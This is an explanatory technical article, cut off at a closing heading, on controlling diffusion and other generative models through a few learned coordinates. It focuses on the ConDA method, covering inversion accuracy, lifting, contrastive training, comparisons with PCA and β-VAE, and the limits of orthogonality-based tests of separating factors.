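# Editing generative models through a few learned coordinates: control, lifting and faithfulness

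## How a generative model is edited through a few coordinates

A generative model is a neural network that learns from many examples to produce new ones of the same kind, such as photographs of faces or recordings of brain activity. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives these models two goals, which are output that looks like real data and fine-grained, interpretable control over that output. Many of these models build each output from a latent code, or latent, which is a long list of numbers, often thousands. Control is difficult because hardly any single number in the list corresponds to something a person would want to change. The space of all such lists is the full latent space.

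One way to control a generative model is to leave it unchanged and add a small set of learned coordinates. Each latent gets a summary of perhaps three numbers, which should track factors, meaning properties of the output such as the strength of a smile or the time in a flow. An editor changes the summary, maps it back to a full latent, and has the model decode it into an image. Sandilya, Perez and colleagues (2026) built such a system, ConDA, in *Contrastive Diffusion Alignment* and tested it mostly on scientific data.

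### From code to output

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of an encoder network, which compresses an image to a latent, and a decoder network, which rebuilds the image from that latent. In an ordinary autoencoder, a latent picked at random usually decodes to nonsense. A VAE adds a training penalty that pulls the encoder's latents towards a standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, so a new latent drawn from that distribution should decode to a sensible image. The images tend to be blurry. Lai and colleagues trace the blur to the training objective, under which the decoder minimises its squared error by averaging different images that the encoder sends to overlapping regions.

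A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator turns a vector of random noise, called the latent, into an image in one pass, and the discriminator tries to tell generated images from real ones. GANs can produce high-quality images, but their training is known to be unstable. They also lack an encoder, so editing a real photograph first requires finding a latent that the generator turns into a close match.

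In a diffusion model, a fixed process adds noise to training images in many small steps until only noise remains. A network learns to predict the added noise from the noisy image and the step number. Generation starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Early samplers also added new randomness at every step, so the same starting noise could produce very different images. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, removed that randomness. With their sampler, DDIM, the starting noise determines the image, and 20 steps often produce much the same image as 1,000, apart from fine detail. Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Combinations of Latents in Generative Models*, make the same point about flow matching, a newer family of models that carries noise to data along a learned velocity field. In both families the starting noise can therefore serve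 as the latent.

That latent is as large as whatever the model denoises. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels holds 196,608 numbers. *Latent diffusion* reduces this number. In the design that *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced, an autoencoder first compresses the image, and diffusion runs entirely in the compressed space. ConDA uses an autoencoder from that line of work to turn the 256 × 256 × 3 image into a 32 × 32 × 4 block, which holds 4,096 numbers, one forty-eighth of the original.

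### Five steps and a smile

Sandilya and colleagues explain their procedure with a short video of one person whose face goes from neutral to smiling and back. Each frame comes with intensity scores from 0 to 5 for twelve facial movements, called "action units" in a standard coding system. A smile raises the scores for pulling up the corners of the lips and for parting the lips. Suppose an editor wants to make the smile stronger or weaker.

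The editor first *inverts* each frame, which means recovering the latent from which the model would regenerate it. The autoencoder compresses the frame to a clean code of 4,096 numbers, and the diffusion process then runs backwards, turning this code into noise. ConDA treats the noise, which also has 4,096 numbers, as the latent, rather than the clean code. A video of several thousand frames becomes a path of several thousand points in the full latent space.

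Next, a small network *embeds* each latent, together with its label, as a point with three coordinates. Contrastive training pulls the points for latents with similar labels together and pushes the others apart, so frames with similar expressions should land near one another. The number of coordinates is chosen empirically, and the fluid images needed eight.

The editor then moves through the coordinates, for example along a curve from the neutral region to the smiling one. Stepping along such a curve and decoding at each step is called a traversal. The appeal of working in three dimensions instead of 4,096 is that the curve is short, smooth and easy to plot.

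Each point on that curve has only three coordinates, but the decoder takes a latent of 4,096 numbers. Mapping a point back to a latent is called *lifting*, and it has no unique answer because many latents share the same three coordinates. ConDA keeps a bank of latents paired with their coordinates, and lifts an edited point by taking a weighted average of the stored latents whose coordinates are closest to it.

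Finally, the model *decodes* the lifted latent. The diffusion sampler runs forwards from noise to a clean code, and the autoencoder expands the code to a 256 × 256 × 3 image.

Sandilya and colleagues describe this as separating editing from rendering, with the edit made in the small space and the image generated in the large one. Three coordinates are too few to encode whose face it is, how the light falls, or which way the head points, unless those vary with the labels. Whatever the coordinates omit has to come from the stored latents or from the model. The sampler also receives the target label, in this case the action-unit scores of the desired expression. Both the lifted latent and the label therefore push the output towards a smile, so a smiling result alone is not enough to determine how much the coordinates contributed.

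### Running a diffusion model backwards

Everything after the first step depends on inversion, so its errors matter. Let $z_0$ be the clean code of an image and $z_T$ the noise at the far end. A number $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the clean code survives at step $t$: the noisy code is $z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise. The network's estimate of that noise is $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, y)$, with $y$ the label. One DDIM step towards the image is

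$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,y)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} \;+\; \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,y).$$

The fraction is the model's current estimate of the clean code, obtained by subtracting the predicted noise and rescaling. The last term adds the same predicted noise back at the slightly lower level for step $t-1$.

Inversion needs the opposite, $z_t$ from $z_{t-1}$. Rearranging the formula is simple algebra, but the result calls for the network's prediction at $z_t$, the very quantity one is trying to find. DDIM inversion gets round this by evaluating the network at $z_{t-1}$ instead. If $\hat\epsilon$ stands for that substitute prediction, the step towards noise is

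$$z_t \approx \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_{t-1}}}\,\Bigl(z_{t-1} - \hat\epsilon\,\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\Bigr) + \hat\epsilon\,\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}.$$

If the steps are small, neighbouring codes are nearly alike, so the substitution causes little error. Song and colleagues encoded and decoded the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The mean squared error fell from 0.014 with 10 steps to 0.0009 with 100 and 0.0001 with 1,000.

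The small errors add up, and the denoising path drifts further and further from the inversion path (*Latent Bias Alignment for High-Fidelity Diffusion Inversion in Real-World Image Reconstruction*, 2026). The drift can also grow on its own. *Free Lunch for Stabilizing Rectified Flow Inversion* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues on high-dimensional maps between noise and images, in which a small disturbance of the latent can cause a large reconstruction error. Using more steps only partly helps. In *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2026) found that the substitution is worst in the first inversion steps, nearest the clean image, and stays poor there even with 1,000 steps.

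Two remedies are common. Fixed-point iteration takes a guess at $z_t$, feeds it into the right-hand side of the exact formula, takes the answer as a better guess, and repeats until the answer stops changing. A reversible solver avoids the guess altogether. Blasingame and Liu (2025), in *Rex*, adapt to diffusion models a scheme by McCallum and Foster that carries two copies of the state, $x$ and $w$, and updates them in turn:

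$$x_{n+1} = w_n + \zeta\,(x_n - w_n) + \Phi_h(t_n, w_n), \qquad w_{n+1} = w_n - \Phi_{-h}(t_{n+1},x_{n+1}).$$

Here $\Phi_h$ is the increment that an ordinary solver would add over a step of size $h$, and $\zeta$ is a coupling constant just below 1 (0.9999 in ConDA). In the backward direction, $x_{n+1}$ and $w_{n+1}$ are known, so the right-hand equation gives $w_n$ exactly, and the left-hand equation then gives $x_n$. Neither calculation needs the network's value at an unknown point, and a round trip recovers the original values to nearly machine precision.

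### Does the round trip return the same image?

Sandilya and colleagues tested ConDA on five datasets:

- The cylinder-flow set contains 246,000 images from 82 simulations of fluid streaming past a cylinder, with time as the label.
- The calcium-imaging set contains 706,452 microscope images of neurons in the prefrontal cortex of mice that were switching between task rules, with recording session and frame number as labels.
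- DISFA, the source of the smile, contains 261,576 frames of 27 people who watched videos meant to provoke emotion.
- The brain-stimulation set contains 569,520 images of the electric field that a magnetic coil would induce in the heads of 121 patients with depression; it comes from simulations, and the coil's angle is the label.
- The monkey-reaching set records the firing of 182 neurons during delayed arm movements, with hand velocity as the label. It has no images, and its latents have 16 numbers per time point.

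For images, the reconstruction check uses two measures of similarity to a reference image. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the mean squared pixel error on a logarithmic scale in decibels, so a 10 dB increase means one tenth of the squared error. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and local pattern in small windows, and equals 1 for identical images.

The autoencoder sets a ceiling on both, because it discards detail before the diffusion model sees anything. On cylinder flow, compressing and expanding an image with no diffusion in between gives 35.87 dB. That corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 1.6 per cent of the full range, or four grey levels out of 255. The question for inversion is how much further the quality drops when the code also travels to noise and back. The PSNR figures, in decibels, are these:

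| Images | Autoencoder alone | With DDIM, 1,000 steps | With Rex-RK4, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder flow | 35.87 | 35.94 | 35.91 |
| Calcium imaging | 38.61 | 38.63 | 38.64 |
| DISFA faces | 39.07 | 39.05 | 39.13 |

Inversion loses almost no reconstruction quality here. Several entries exceed the ceiling by at most 0.07 dB, which Sandilya and colleagues attribute to numerical noise, and SSIM agrees to two decimals across each row. Rex-RK4, a reversible solver built on a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, is also much faster, taking 0.10 seconds per fluid image against 2.31 for DDIM. Comparing its 8 steps with DDIM's 1,000 slightly overstates the saving, because each Rex-RK4 step makes two Runge–Kutta updates with four network calls apiece. Eight steps therefore take about 64 calls, which is still a large saving. In a similar test, the team trained a separate encoder to invert a GAN,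 and its reconstructions of the fluid images reached 30.9 dB, compared with 35.8 dB for DDIM inversion.

The check is narrow, though, because it decodes the unedited latent that inversion produced, so an error made during inversion can cancel during sampling. Zeng and colleagues show that even an inaccurate latent can reconstruct an image well. They drew a random latent, generated an image from it, inverted the image, and compared the recovered latent with the true one. They then decoded the point halfway between the two latents, which should reproduce the original image if both are sound. On faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the fixed-point method AIDI had a reconstruction error about 1,500 times smaller than that of plain DDIM inversion. Yet its latent error was slightly larger (0.88 against 0.80, where guessing all zeros would score about 1), and the error of its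 halfway images was nearly three times as large (1.30 against 0.45).

Fixed-point methods do not always recover worse latents. On bedrooms and churches, AIDI beat DDIM inversion on all three measures. A hybrid proposed in the same study, which inverts the first step by gradient descent and the rest by fixed-point iteration, cut the latent error on faces to 0.24 but took 76 seconds per image instead of 1.5. The experiments used 50 steps and models that take no labels and work directly on pixels, so the reasoning carries over to ConDA but the numbers do not. The reasoning matters for editing because an edit always moves away from the inverted latent, and going halfway to a neighbouring point is about the mildest such move. Real photographs have no true latent to compare with. Bodin and colleagues found many inverted latents that reconstruct well but lack the statistics of the noise the model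 trained on.

Diffusion models do not always reconstruct images almost perfectly. *When Does High-CFG Diffusion Inversion Fail?* (2026) examines Stable Diffusion v1.4, a text-to-image model, under classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's influence. With a guidance scale of 7, 50 steps and fixed-point inversion, reconstruction was sometimes nearly exact and sometimes failed severely. ConDA's image results come from models trained on the same kinds of images that were later inverted, with measured labels in place of text. That setting is easier, and fair for laboratory data, but anyone who wants to edit arbitrary pictures with a text-to-image model would have to check reconstruction again.

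### Four questions about an edited image

Moving the coordinates raises four questions beyond whether the machinery can reproduce its input. An edit can do well on any one of them and fail on another.

An edit may leave the output unchanged. If the neutral point and the edited point have the same nearest neighbours in the bank, the lifted latent barely moves and the face stays as it was. Comparing the original and edited images pixel by pixel shows whether the output changed, but a large difference could come from a new haircut as easily as from a smile.

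To check whether an edit changed the intended factor by the intended amount, someone has to measure that factor in the decoded image. For a smile, this could mean scoring the face's action units again. Sandilya and colleagues compute root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and true values, on the coordinates rather than on pixels. An RMSE of zero means that the path went to the right place in the small space, but the decoded face might still not smile.

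An edit that strengthens a smile may also turn the head, raise the brows or make the face look more like another person's. These unintended changes are called leakage, and they are easy to miss when researchers measure only the smile.

The plausibility of the output is usually measured with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which feeds real and generated images to an image-recognition network and compares the statistics of the features it extracts. A lower score is better. In Song and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, FID fell from 13.36 with 10 sampling steps to 4.04 with 1,000. On fluid images, Sandilya and colleagues' diffusion model scored 0.47, compared with 0.67 for a GAN. FID compares whole sets of images and doesn't check each image against its target, so a set of realistic neutral faces could score well even if every face was supposed to smile.

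When a real frame of the desired state exists, PSNR and SSIM each combine these questions into one score by comparing the edit with that frame. ConDA uses this comparison in its tests on held-out video frames. The score falls if the smile is too weak, the head has turned or the skin looks like wax, but it does not show which of these happened. Neither score can be computed for a counterfactual edit, which moves a subject towards a state that nobody observed in that subject, because no real frame exists. For example, ConDA takes the simulated electric field of a patient whose depression did not respond to stimulation and moves it towards the pattern typical of patients who did respond.

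## Finding or learning the coordinates

Every edit described so far moves along a few coordinates, and the methods for finding those coordinates differ mainly in how much a person must supply. Some need only the generative model, some need a handful of chosen examples, and ConDA needs a label for every latent it trains on. Less supervision saves work at the start, but someone must then find out what each coordinate does to the image.

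### Directions that need no labels

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest way to get coordinates without labels. It finds the direction along which a set of points spreads most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining spread, and so on. A latent's positions along the first few directions summarize it.

Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, applied PCA to GANs that other groups had already trained. One of these, StyleGAN, first passes its random noise through a small network to get a vector $w$ of 512 numbers, which then controls every layer of the generator. The team drew many noise vectors, computed $w$ for each, and ran PCA on the results. If the columns of a matrix $V$ are the components and a vector $x$ holds the slider settings, the edited image comes from

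$$w' = w + Vx.$$

BigGAN has no such intermediate vector. Its latent is raw noise, which varies equally in all directions, so PCA can't rank them. Härkönen and colleagues instead ran PCA on the activations of an early layer, then used linear regression to find the latent direction that best matched each component. Diffusion models have the same problem because their latent is also Gaussian noise. PCA may still find some structure in ConDA's latents, because they come from inverted video frames and consecutive frames are nearly alike.

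On a StyleGAN2 model of faces, the first component changed apparent gender and little else, while the second turned the head and changed gender together. Applying the second component only to the generator's first three layers turned the head with less change in gender and identity. In every model explored, large changes in viewpoint and shape came from the first 20 components, and the first 100 of the 512 were enough to describe an image's overall appearance.

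Other properties still changed together even when edits were limited to selected layers. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, and rotating a dog often opened its mouth. Härkönen and colleagues suggest that these links come from the training photographs, since marketing pictures tend to show sports cars on open roads. PCA cannot break such a link, because it ranks directions by how much the latents vary, and properties that vary together can easily share a component. In their comparison, the PCA directions often looked much like those that earlier researchers had found using labels, but tended to mix factors slightly more. A user still has to inspect and name each component.

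A single set of straight directions also fits badly if the latents of real examples lie in a curved region, or manifold. A long step along a straight line then ends outside the region, where the model's output becomes unreliable. *LatentGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers the latents with overlapping balls and runs PCA separately inside each one. The size of the balls is chosen by measuring how the spread in each direction grows with the radius. The spread grows in proportion to the radius in directions where the region extends, but with the square of the radius in directions where it only bends. For example, a circle of radius 10 departs from its tangent by 0.05 at a distance of 1 and by 0.2 at a distance of 2. The spread from noise hardly grows. The number of coordinates is the number of directions with proportional growth, which was five for a set of wild-animal images.

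Six local components gave smaller errors than eight global ones, but this did not make people more accurate at recreating images. In a study with 15 students, each participant recreated six target images with LatentGandr and six with GANSlider, an existing interface whose sliders follow global PCA directions. Both tools offered eight dimensions. Accuracy was similar, but LatentGandr took more interactions and more time. Participants found it easier to get started with LatentGandr and easier to fine-tune with GANSlider. With both tools, they had some trouble telling which visual feature a control changed. A closer fit to the shape of the latent space therefore doesn't guarantee that users will understand what a coordinate does.

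*Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also derives directions from the denoising network itself. The method starts from the fraction in the DDIM formula, which is the model's estimate of the clean image at noise level $t$. It computes the estimate's Jacobian, a matrix that records how each number in the estimate responds to a small change in each number of the noisy image $x_t$. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into pairs of directions, $v_i$ in the noisy image and $u_i$ in the estimate, each with a strength $\sigma_i$. Moving $x_t$ by a distance $\lambda$ along $v_i$ changes the estimate by about $\lambda\sigma_i u_i$. On a scale where 0 is the clean image and 1 is pure noise, the Jacobian's rank stayed below a tenth of the image's dimension for $t$ between 0.2 and 0.7, so only a small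 share of the possible directions affects the estimate in that range.

This method, LOCO Edit, also addresses one kind of leakage. The user marks a region, such as the mouth, and Chen and colleagues compute one Jacobian for that region and another for everything outside it. They take a direction that changes the mouth and use the second Jacobian to remove the part that would also change pixels outside it, so a small step should leave the rest of the picture as it was. This protects only pixels outside the region, so it wouldn't prevent an edit from also making the mouth look older. The Jacobian's low rank also disappears near pure noise, where ConDA stores its latents, so the low-rank finding doesn't transfer directly to them.

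### Coordinates from a few chosen examples

A user who cannot label thousands of images can often pick out a few good ones. Bodin and colleagues turn such a choice into coordinates. They place the latents of $K$ examples side by side as the columns of a matrix $X$ and apply a QR decomposition, which yields a matrix $U$ of $K$ perpendicular columns of unit length. The first column points along the first example, the second along whatever part of the second example is perpendicular to the first, and so on. A list of $K$ numbers, $h$, then picks out the point $Uh$, which is a weighted combination of the original examples with weights

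$$w = X^{\dagger}Uh,$$

where $X^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $X$. After a rescaling that gives the combination the statistics of ordinary noise, the model decodes it.

Bodin and colleagues used five images of sports cars to define a five-dimensional subspace of Stable Diffusion 3, a flow matching model, and generated a grid of new cars from it. They did the same with three designs in a model of 3D shapes, then simulated the wave drag of 10,000 designs on a two-dimensional slice of the resulting subspace. They did not need to adjust the procedure for the second model.

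The meaning of a coordinate here depends on the examples. Moving towards one car brings in everything that distinguishes it from the others, including its colour, the camera angle and the road behind it. To get a coordinate for colour alone, a user would need examples that differ only in colour, and choosing them is a form of supervision.

Willis, Duckworth and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Optimisation over the Outputs of Generative Models*, build on this construction in a method called O3. Their aim is to search for outputs that score well on some test, such as how closely an image matches a description. The plain weights are wasteful for a search, because after rescaling, the weights $w$ and $2w$ give the same latent. O3 therefore allows only non-negative weights of unit length, which form a curved patch of a sphere, and flattens the patch into a cube:

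$$z = Z\,\phi(u), \qquad u \in [0,1]^{K-1}.$$

Here the columns of $Z$ are the example latents, $u$ holds the coordinates, and $\phi$ maps the cube back to the sphere. Three examples give an eighth of an ordinary sphere, which flattens into a square with two coordinates. In general, $K$ examples yield $K-1$ coordinates. Willis and colleagues chose $\phi$ so that points close together in the cube give latents separated by a small angle. In tests on images and proteins, pairs of latents at smaller angles had more similar scores, a pattern that a standard optimiser can use.

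In the image test of O3, a text-to-image model received only the prompt "A vehicle", and a scoring model rated its output against a hidden, more detailed prompt that specified an attribute, a type of vehicle and a setting. O3 found better images than those found by drawing the same number at random and keeping the best. With 2 or 8 coordinates it did about as well as the weights of Bodin and colleagues, and with 89 coordinates it did clearly better. In very small spaces, random search was nearly as good as an optimiser, since those spaces are easy to search and contain few solutions.

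The protein results are more mixed. Boltz-2 predicts a protein's structure from its sequence, and Willis and colleagues steered its predictions for the protein calmodulin towards one known shape, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. After 100 scored structures, O3 reached about 0.68, compared with 0.65 for the best of 100 random draws. At 200, a method that reweights samples during generation did better than O3. At 1,000, O3 tied with that method and with one that fine-tunes the model, all at about 0.78. These totals include the structures scored to find good examples. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) also applies O3 to Boltz-2 and divides the scoring budget in the same way, using the first part to find the subspace and the rest to search it.

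The largest gain came with RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins. Willis and colleagues asked it for proteins of 600 amino acids, a length at which direct sampling almost never works. They measured the error between each design and the structure that a second model, AlphaFold2, predicted for it. After 200 attempts, the typical run of random sampling had a best error of 2.33 and no successful designs. O3 with 24 random examples reached an error of 1.19 and found 7 successes. With examples selected from 100 earlier samples, it reached 1.08 and found 12, although the team did not count those 100 samples as attempts. They also relaxed one of the two usual criteria for success, and O3's designs did not meet the original version.

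These results show that a small space can contain good outputs and that an optimiser can find them, but not that any one coordinate controls a factor. In O3 the scoring function replaces the labels used elsewhere, and it rates the whole output at once.

### Why unlabelled data cannot identify the factors

PCA and example-based subspaces allow only simple combinations of latents, so one might expect a more flexible network to separate the factors on its own. The best-known attempt is the $\beta$-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017. It multiplies the VAE's penalty for latents that stray from the standard Gaussian distribution, $p(z)$, by a constant, so that training maximises

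$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\bigl[\log p(x|z)\bigr] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr).$$

The first term rewards the decoder for rebuilding the image $x$ from its latent $z$. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution $q$ is from $p$. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives the ordinary VAE. A larger $\beta$ pushes the latent coordinates harder to be independent, in the hope that each will represent a separate factor.

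Locatello and colleagues showed in 2019 that unlabelled data alone cannot establish that a model's independent coordinates match the separate factors behind the images. Suppose a face has two factors, a smile $s$ and a head turn $h$, which are independent and standard Gaussian. Define two new coordinates, $a = (s+h)/\sqrt{2}$ and $b = (s-h)/\sqrt{2}$. These are also independent and standard Gaussian, and a decoder that first converts $a$ and $b$ back to $s$ and $h$ produces the same images with the same frequencies. Yet raising $a$ by 1 with $b$ fixed raises both the smile and the turn by about 0.71. Unlabelled photographs cannot distinguish the two models, however many there are, because both models fit every photograph equally well.

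Ganguli, Ramachandra and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling*, summarise the result as ruling out unsupervised separation of factors only when there are no suitable inductive biases, meaning assumptions built into the model or training method. GANSpace shows how such biases can help, since its cleaner head rotation depended on StyleGAN's division into layers. Ganguli and colleagues add that unsupervised methods give very different results from one trained model to the next. Without labels, it is hard to know which model has separated the factors well.

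Later work has mostly responded by adding information. The identifiable VAE, introduced by Khemakhem and colleagues in 2020, makes the expected distribution of the latents depend on an auxiliary variable, such as a measured factor, and has a theoretical guarantee that it can recover the factors. The face example illustrates why labels help. Suppose the labels require that faces with a smile score of 3 have latents centred on a smile of 3 and a head turn of 0. In the coordinates $a$ and $b$, the same faces would centre on 2.1 and 2.1, so the mixed model no longer fits. The guarantee does not ensure that training succeeds, and Ganguli and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which such models sometimes ignored the images they were supposed to encode.

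Their own model, Aux-VAE, is designed to separate only the measured factors. It reserves one latent coordinate for each of them and centres that coordinate on the measured value. The remaining coordinates can mix everything else, which keeps reconstruction accurate.

A related assumption is that factors act like independent axes. *Commutator-Induced Uncertainty in VAEs* (Dehdarirad, Felsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which the order of two edits matters, as it does when an object is rotated about two different axes. It applies each pair of learned transformations in both orders and compares the decoded images. On CelebA faces, the model's results differed meaningfully between the two orders. Simple displacements in ConDA's coordinates cannot reproduce this effect, because adding two displacements reaches the same point in either order.

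### Training the coordinates on labels

ConDA uses labels from the start. Sandilya and colleagues train its encoder with CEBRA, a software library that Schneider, Lee and Mathis published in 2023 for analysing neural recordings together with behaviour. Training picks one latent as the anchor, $s$, and compares it with the others. Latents whose labels match the anchor's are its positives, $P(s)$, and the rest are its negatives. With $c_s$ for the coordinates of latent $s$, the closeness of $s$ to another latent $a$ is

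$$k(s,a) = e^{-\lVert c_s-c_a\rVert^2/\tau},$$

and the contrastive loss for an anchor and one of its positives, $p$, is

$$\ell(s,p) = -\log\frac{k(s,p)}{\sum_{a\neq s}k(s,a)}.$$

The numerator measures how close the anchor is to one positive. It equals 1 when the two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the temperature $\tau$. The denominator sums the same quantity over every latent except the anchor, positive or negative, so the fraction is the positive's share of the total. The negative logarithm turns a share near 1 into a loss near 0. The full loss averages these values over each anchor's positives, then over all anchors.

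Suppose the temperature is 1 and an anchor has one positive at a squared distance of 0.25 and two negatives at squared distances of 1 and 4. Their closeness values are 0.779, 0.368 and 0.018, which add up to 1.165. The positive's share is 0.669, and the loss is about 0.40. If training moves the positive onto the anchor, its closeness rises to 1 and the loss falls to 0.33. If training instead leaves the positive in place and moves the nearer negative to a squared distance of 4, the loss falls to about 0.05. In this arrangement, pushing away a nearby negative lowers the loss far more than pulling in a positive that is already close.

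The loss mainly shapes small neighbourhoods. With the same numbers, the nearer negative makes up 32 per cent of the denominator and the farther one less than 2 per cent, so training puts little pressure on points that are already far away. A higher temperature spreads the pressure more widely, and at $\tau = 4$ the farther negative's share rises to about 18 per cent. Sandilya and colleagues list this emphasis on local geometry among ConDA's limitations, because it may distort long moves through the coordinates.

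The paper defines positives in two ways. The main text uses latents with equal labels, while the training algorithm uses latents whose labels lie within a window of size $\Delta$. In the calcium-imaging data, session and frame number together make every label unique, so the first definition would leave every anchor without a positive. The window definition uses neighbouring frames of the same recording as positives.

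In the fluid data, the label is time. Frames from the same instant in different simulations count as positives, and pulling them together trains the coordinates to ignore everything that differs between simulations, such as cylinder size. Frames within a window just before and after the anchor are also positives, which trains the coordinates to follow the flow within one simulation. Reproducing the method would require knowing the window's width, since a wide window blurs distinct states together and a narrow one leaves few positives.

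A diffusion model that receives labels learns, for each label, to turn standard Gaussian noise into images with that label. Running a perfect version backwards would therefore turn the images for every label into the same distribution of noise, and the latents of smiling faces would be statistically indistinguishable from those of neutral faces. Real models are imperfect, and similar frames from one video still give similar latents, so the encoder can put the frames of a single video in order. But there is less reason to expect a smile to lie in the same direction for different people.

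Sandilya and colleagues also write the encoder as $h_\psi(z_s, y_s)$, with the label $y_s$ as an input. If the network does receive the label, it can lower the loss by arranging points according to the label alone. The coordinates would then look well organised even if they reflected little about the latent. Training the encoder on latents only, and then testing whether its coordinates predict the labels of new subjects, would show whether the organisation comes from the latents.

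### ConDA against PCA and a β-VAE

Sandilya and colleagues tested whether contrastive training helps by comparing ConDA with PCA and a $\beta$-VAE ($\beta = 4$). They removed short segments from the videos and had each method predict the missing frames. All three used the same data splits and number of coordinates. The table gives the average PSNR of the predicted frames in decibels, followed by the spread.

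| Images | PCA | β-VAE | ConDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder flow | 31.82 ± 2.30 | 32.20 ± 2.55 | 33.90 ± 2.52 |
| Calcium imaging | 34.73 ± 2.29 | 34.62 ± 2.40 | 35.69 ± 2.54 |
| DISFA faces | 34.82 ± 1.03 | 35.76 ± 1.23 | 36.26 ± 1.03 |

ConDA has the highest average on all three datasets. It leads the better of the two alternatives by 1.70 dB on the fluid images (about a third less squared error) and by 0.50 dB on faces (about a tenth less). All of its leads are smaller than the spreads, so the ranges overlap. ConDA could still win on most frames, since some frames may be harder than others for every method, but the paper doesn't give the frame-by-frame comparison that would show this. On the fluid data, the $\beta$-VAE had a slightly lower trajectory error than ConDA (RMSE 7.47 against 7.60).

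Each method also used its own decoder to return from the coordinates to the full latent, so a better score could come from better coordinates or better lifting. When Sandilya and colleagues kept ConDA's coordinates but replaced its nearest-neighbour lifting with a small neural network, the fluid score fell by 3.8 dB, more than twice ConDA's lead over the $\beta$-VAE. Another difference is that ConDA learned from labels, while PCA and the $\beta$-VAE did not. Pairing PCA coordinates with nearest-neighbour lifting would isolate the contribution of the coordinates. Comparing ConDA with another method that uses labels, such as the identifiable VAE, would separate the benefit of contrastive training from that of labels.

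Sandilya and colleagues used a similar test to choose eight coordinates for the fluid images and three for the other datasets. They tried sizes from 2 to 512 and found that predictions lost almost no quality with 3 to 10 coordinates. The software that fits their curves also handles at most ten dimensions. Three coordinates can score well without fully describing a face, because the stored latents supply the rest. GANSpace, which had no bank of stored latents, needed about 100 components for an image's overall appearance.

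### Orthogonal directions and leakage

Sandilya and colleagues also tested whether ConDA separates factors, using the fluid simulations, which differ in their Reynolds number. This number determines whether the flow stays steady or sheds swirling vortices behind the cylinder. They fitted one linear regression to predict time from the coordinates and another to predict the Reynolds number. Each regression's coefficient vector points in the direction in which its prediction increases fastest. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors was 0.0155 in ConDA's space and 0.1014 in the full latent space. They take the lower value as evidence that ConDA separates time from the Reynolds number.

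The angles are about 89 and 84 degrees, so the two directions are close to perpendicular in both spaces. The cosines are hard to compare, though, because the spaces have different numbers of dimensions. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.016. In three dimensions, a random pair would be as close to perpendicular as ConDA's less than 2 per cent of the time, so the small cosine there is probably not due to chance. But the paper gives only one value for each space and does not report how well either regression predicted its factor. If a linear fit predicts time poorly from the coordinates, the direction for time means little.

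The test uses a three-dimensional ConDA space, but the experimental setup specifies eight dimensions for the fluid data. The angle may therefore describe a different embedding from the one used for the fluid results.

Even exact orthogonality would not prevent leakage. GANSpace's components are perpendicular by construction, yet the second one changed both head rotation and gender. Regression vectors describe how to read factors from the coordinates, so if two are perpendicular, a step along the time direction leaves the *predicted* Reynolds number unchanged. The actual number can still change, because a linear fit misses curved relationships. For example, suppose a factor equals the square of the first coordinate and the data are symmetric around zero. A linear regression gives that coordinate a coefficient of zero, but moving along it from 0 to 2 changes the factor from 0 to 4.

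The test also covers only two factors. Neither regression includes the cylinder's radius, which varies from 0.01 to 0.1 metres across the simulations.

Time and the Reynolds number are also unusually easy to separate, because all 82 simulations cover the same span of time, which makes the two independent by design. Facial movements are harder to separate, because people often raise their cheeks when they smile. If almost every smiling frame in the videos also shows raised cheeks, the bank contains few examples of one without the other, and choosing a different direction doesn't add any.

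## Choosing the path through the coordinates

An edit moves from one set of coordinates to another, such as from those of a neutral face to those of a smiling one. The editor has to choose the path between them, and each point on it becomes an image. The simplest path is a straight line, which works when real examples fill the space between the two ends but can fail when the examples lie along a curve.

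Suppose a latent has two coordinates and every real example lies on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, as might happen for a repeating motion such as vortices peeling off a cylinder. The examples at 0 and 180 degrees are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The midpoint of the straight line between them is the origin, where no example lies, so an image decoded from there may not resemble any state of the system.

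Short lines do much less harm. Between examples 10 degrees apart, the midpoint is only 0.004 away from the circle. Chen and colleagues found that, at some noise levels, diffusion models also tolerate straight steps in the noisy image. They moved the noisy image a distance $\lambda$ in one direction and compared the model's estimate of the clean image with the estimate a purely linear response would give. At noise level 0.7, on the scale where 1 is pure noise, the two agreed closely in length and direction even for $\lambda = 40$. For comparison, the pure noise behind a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 55. The result held for several network designs and image collections. However, it concerns a single denoising estimate rather than the finished image and, like the team's low-rank finding, doesn't transfer directly to ConDA's latents.

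### Formulas for a path

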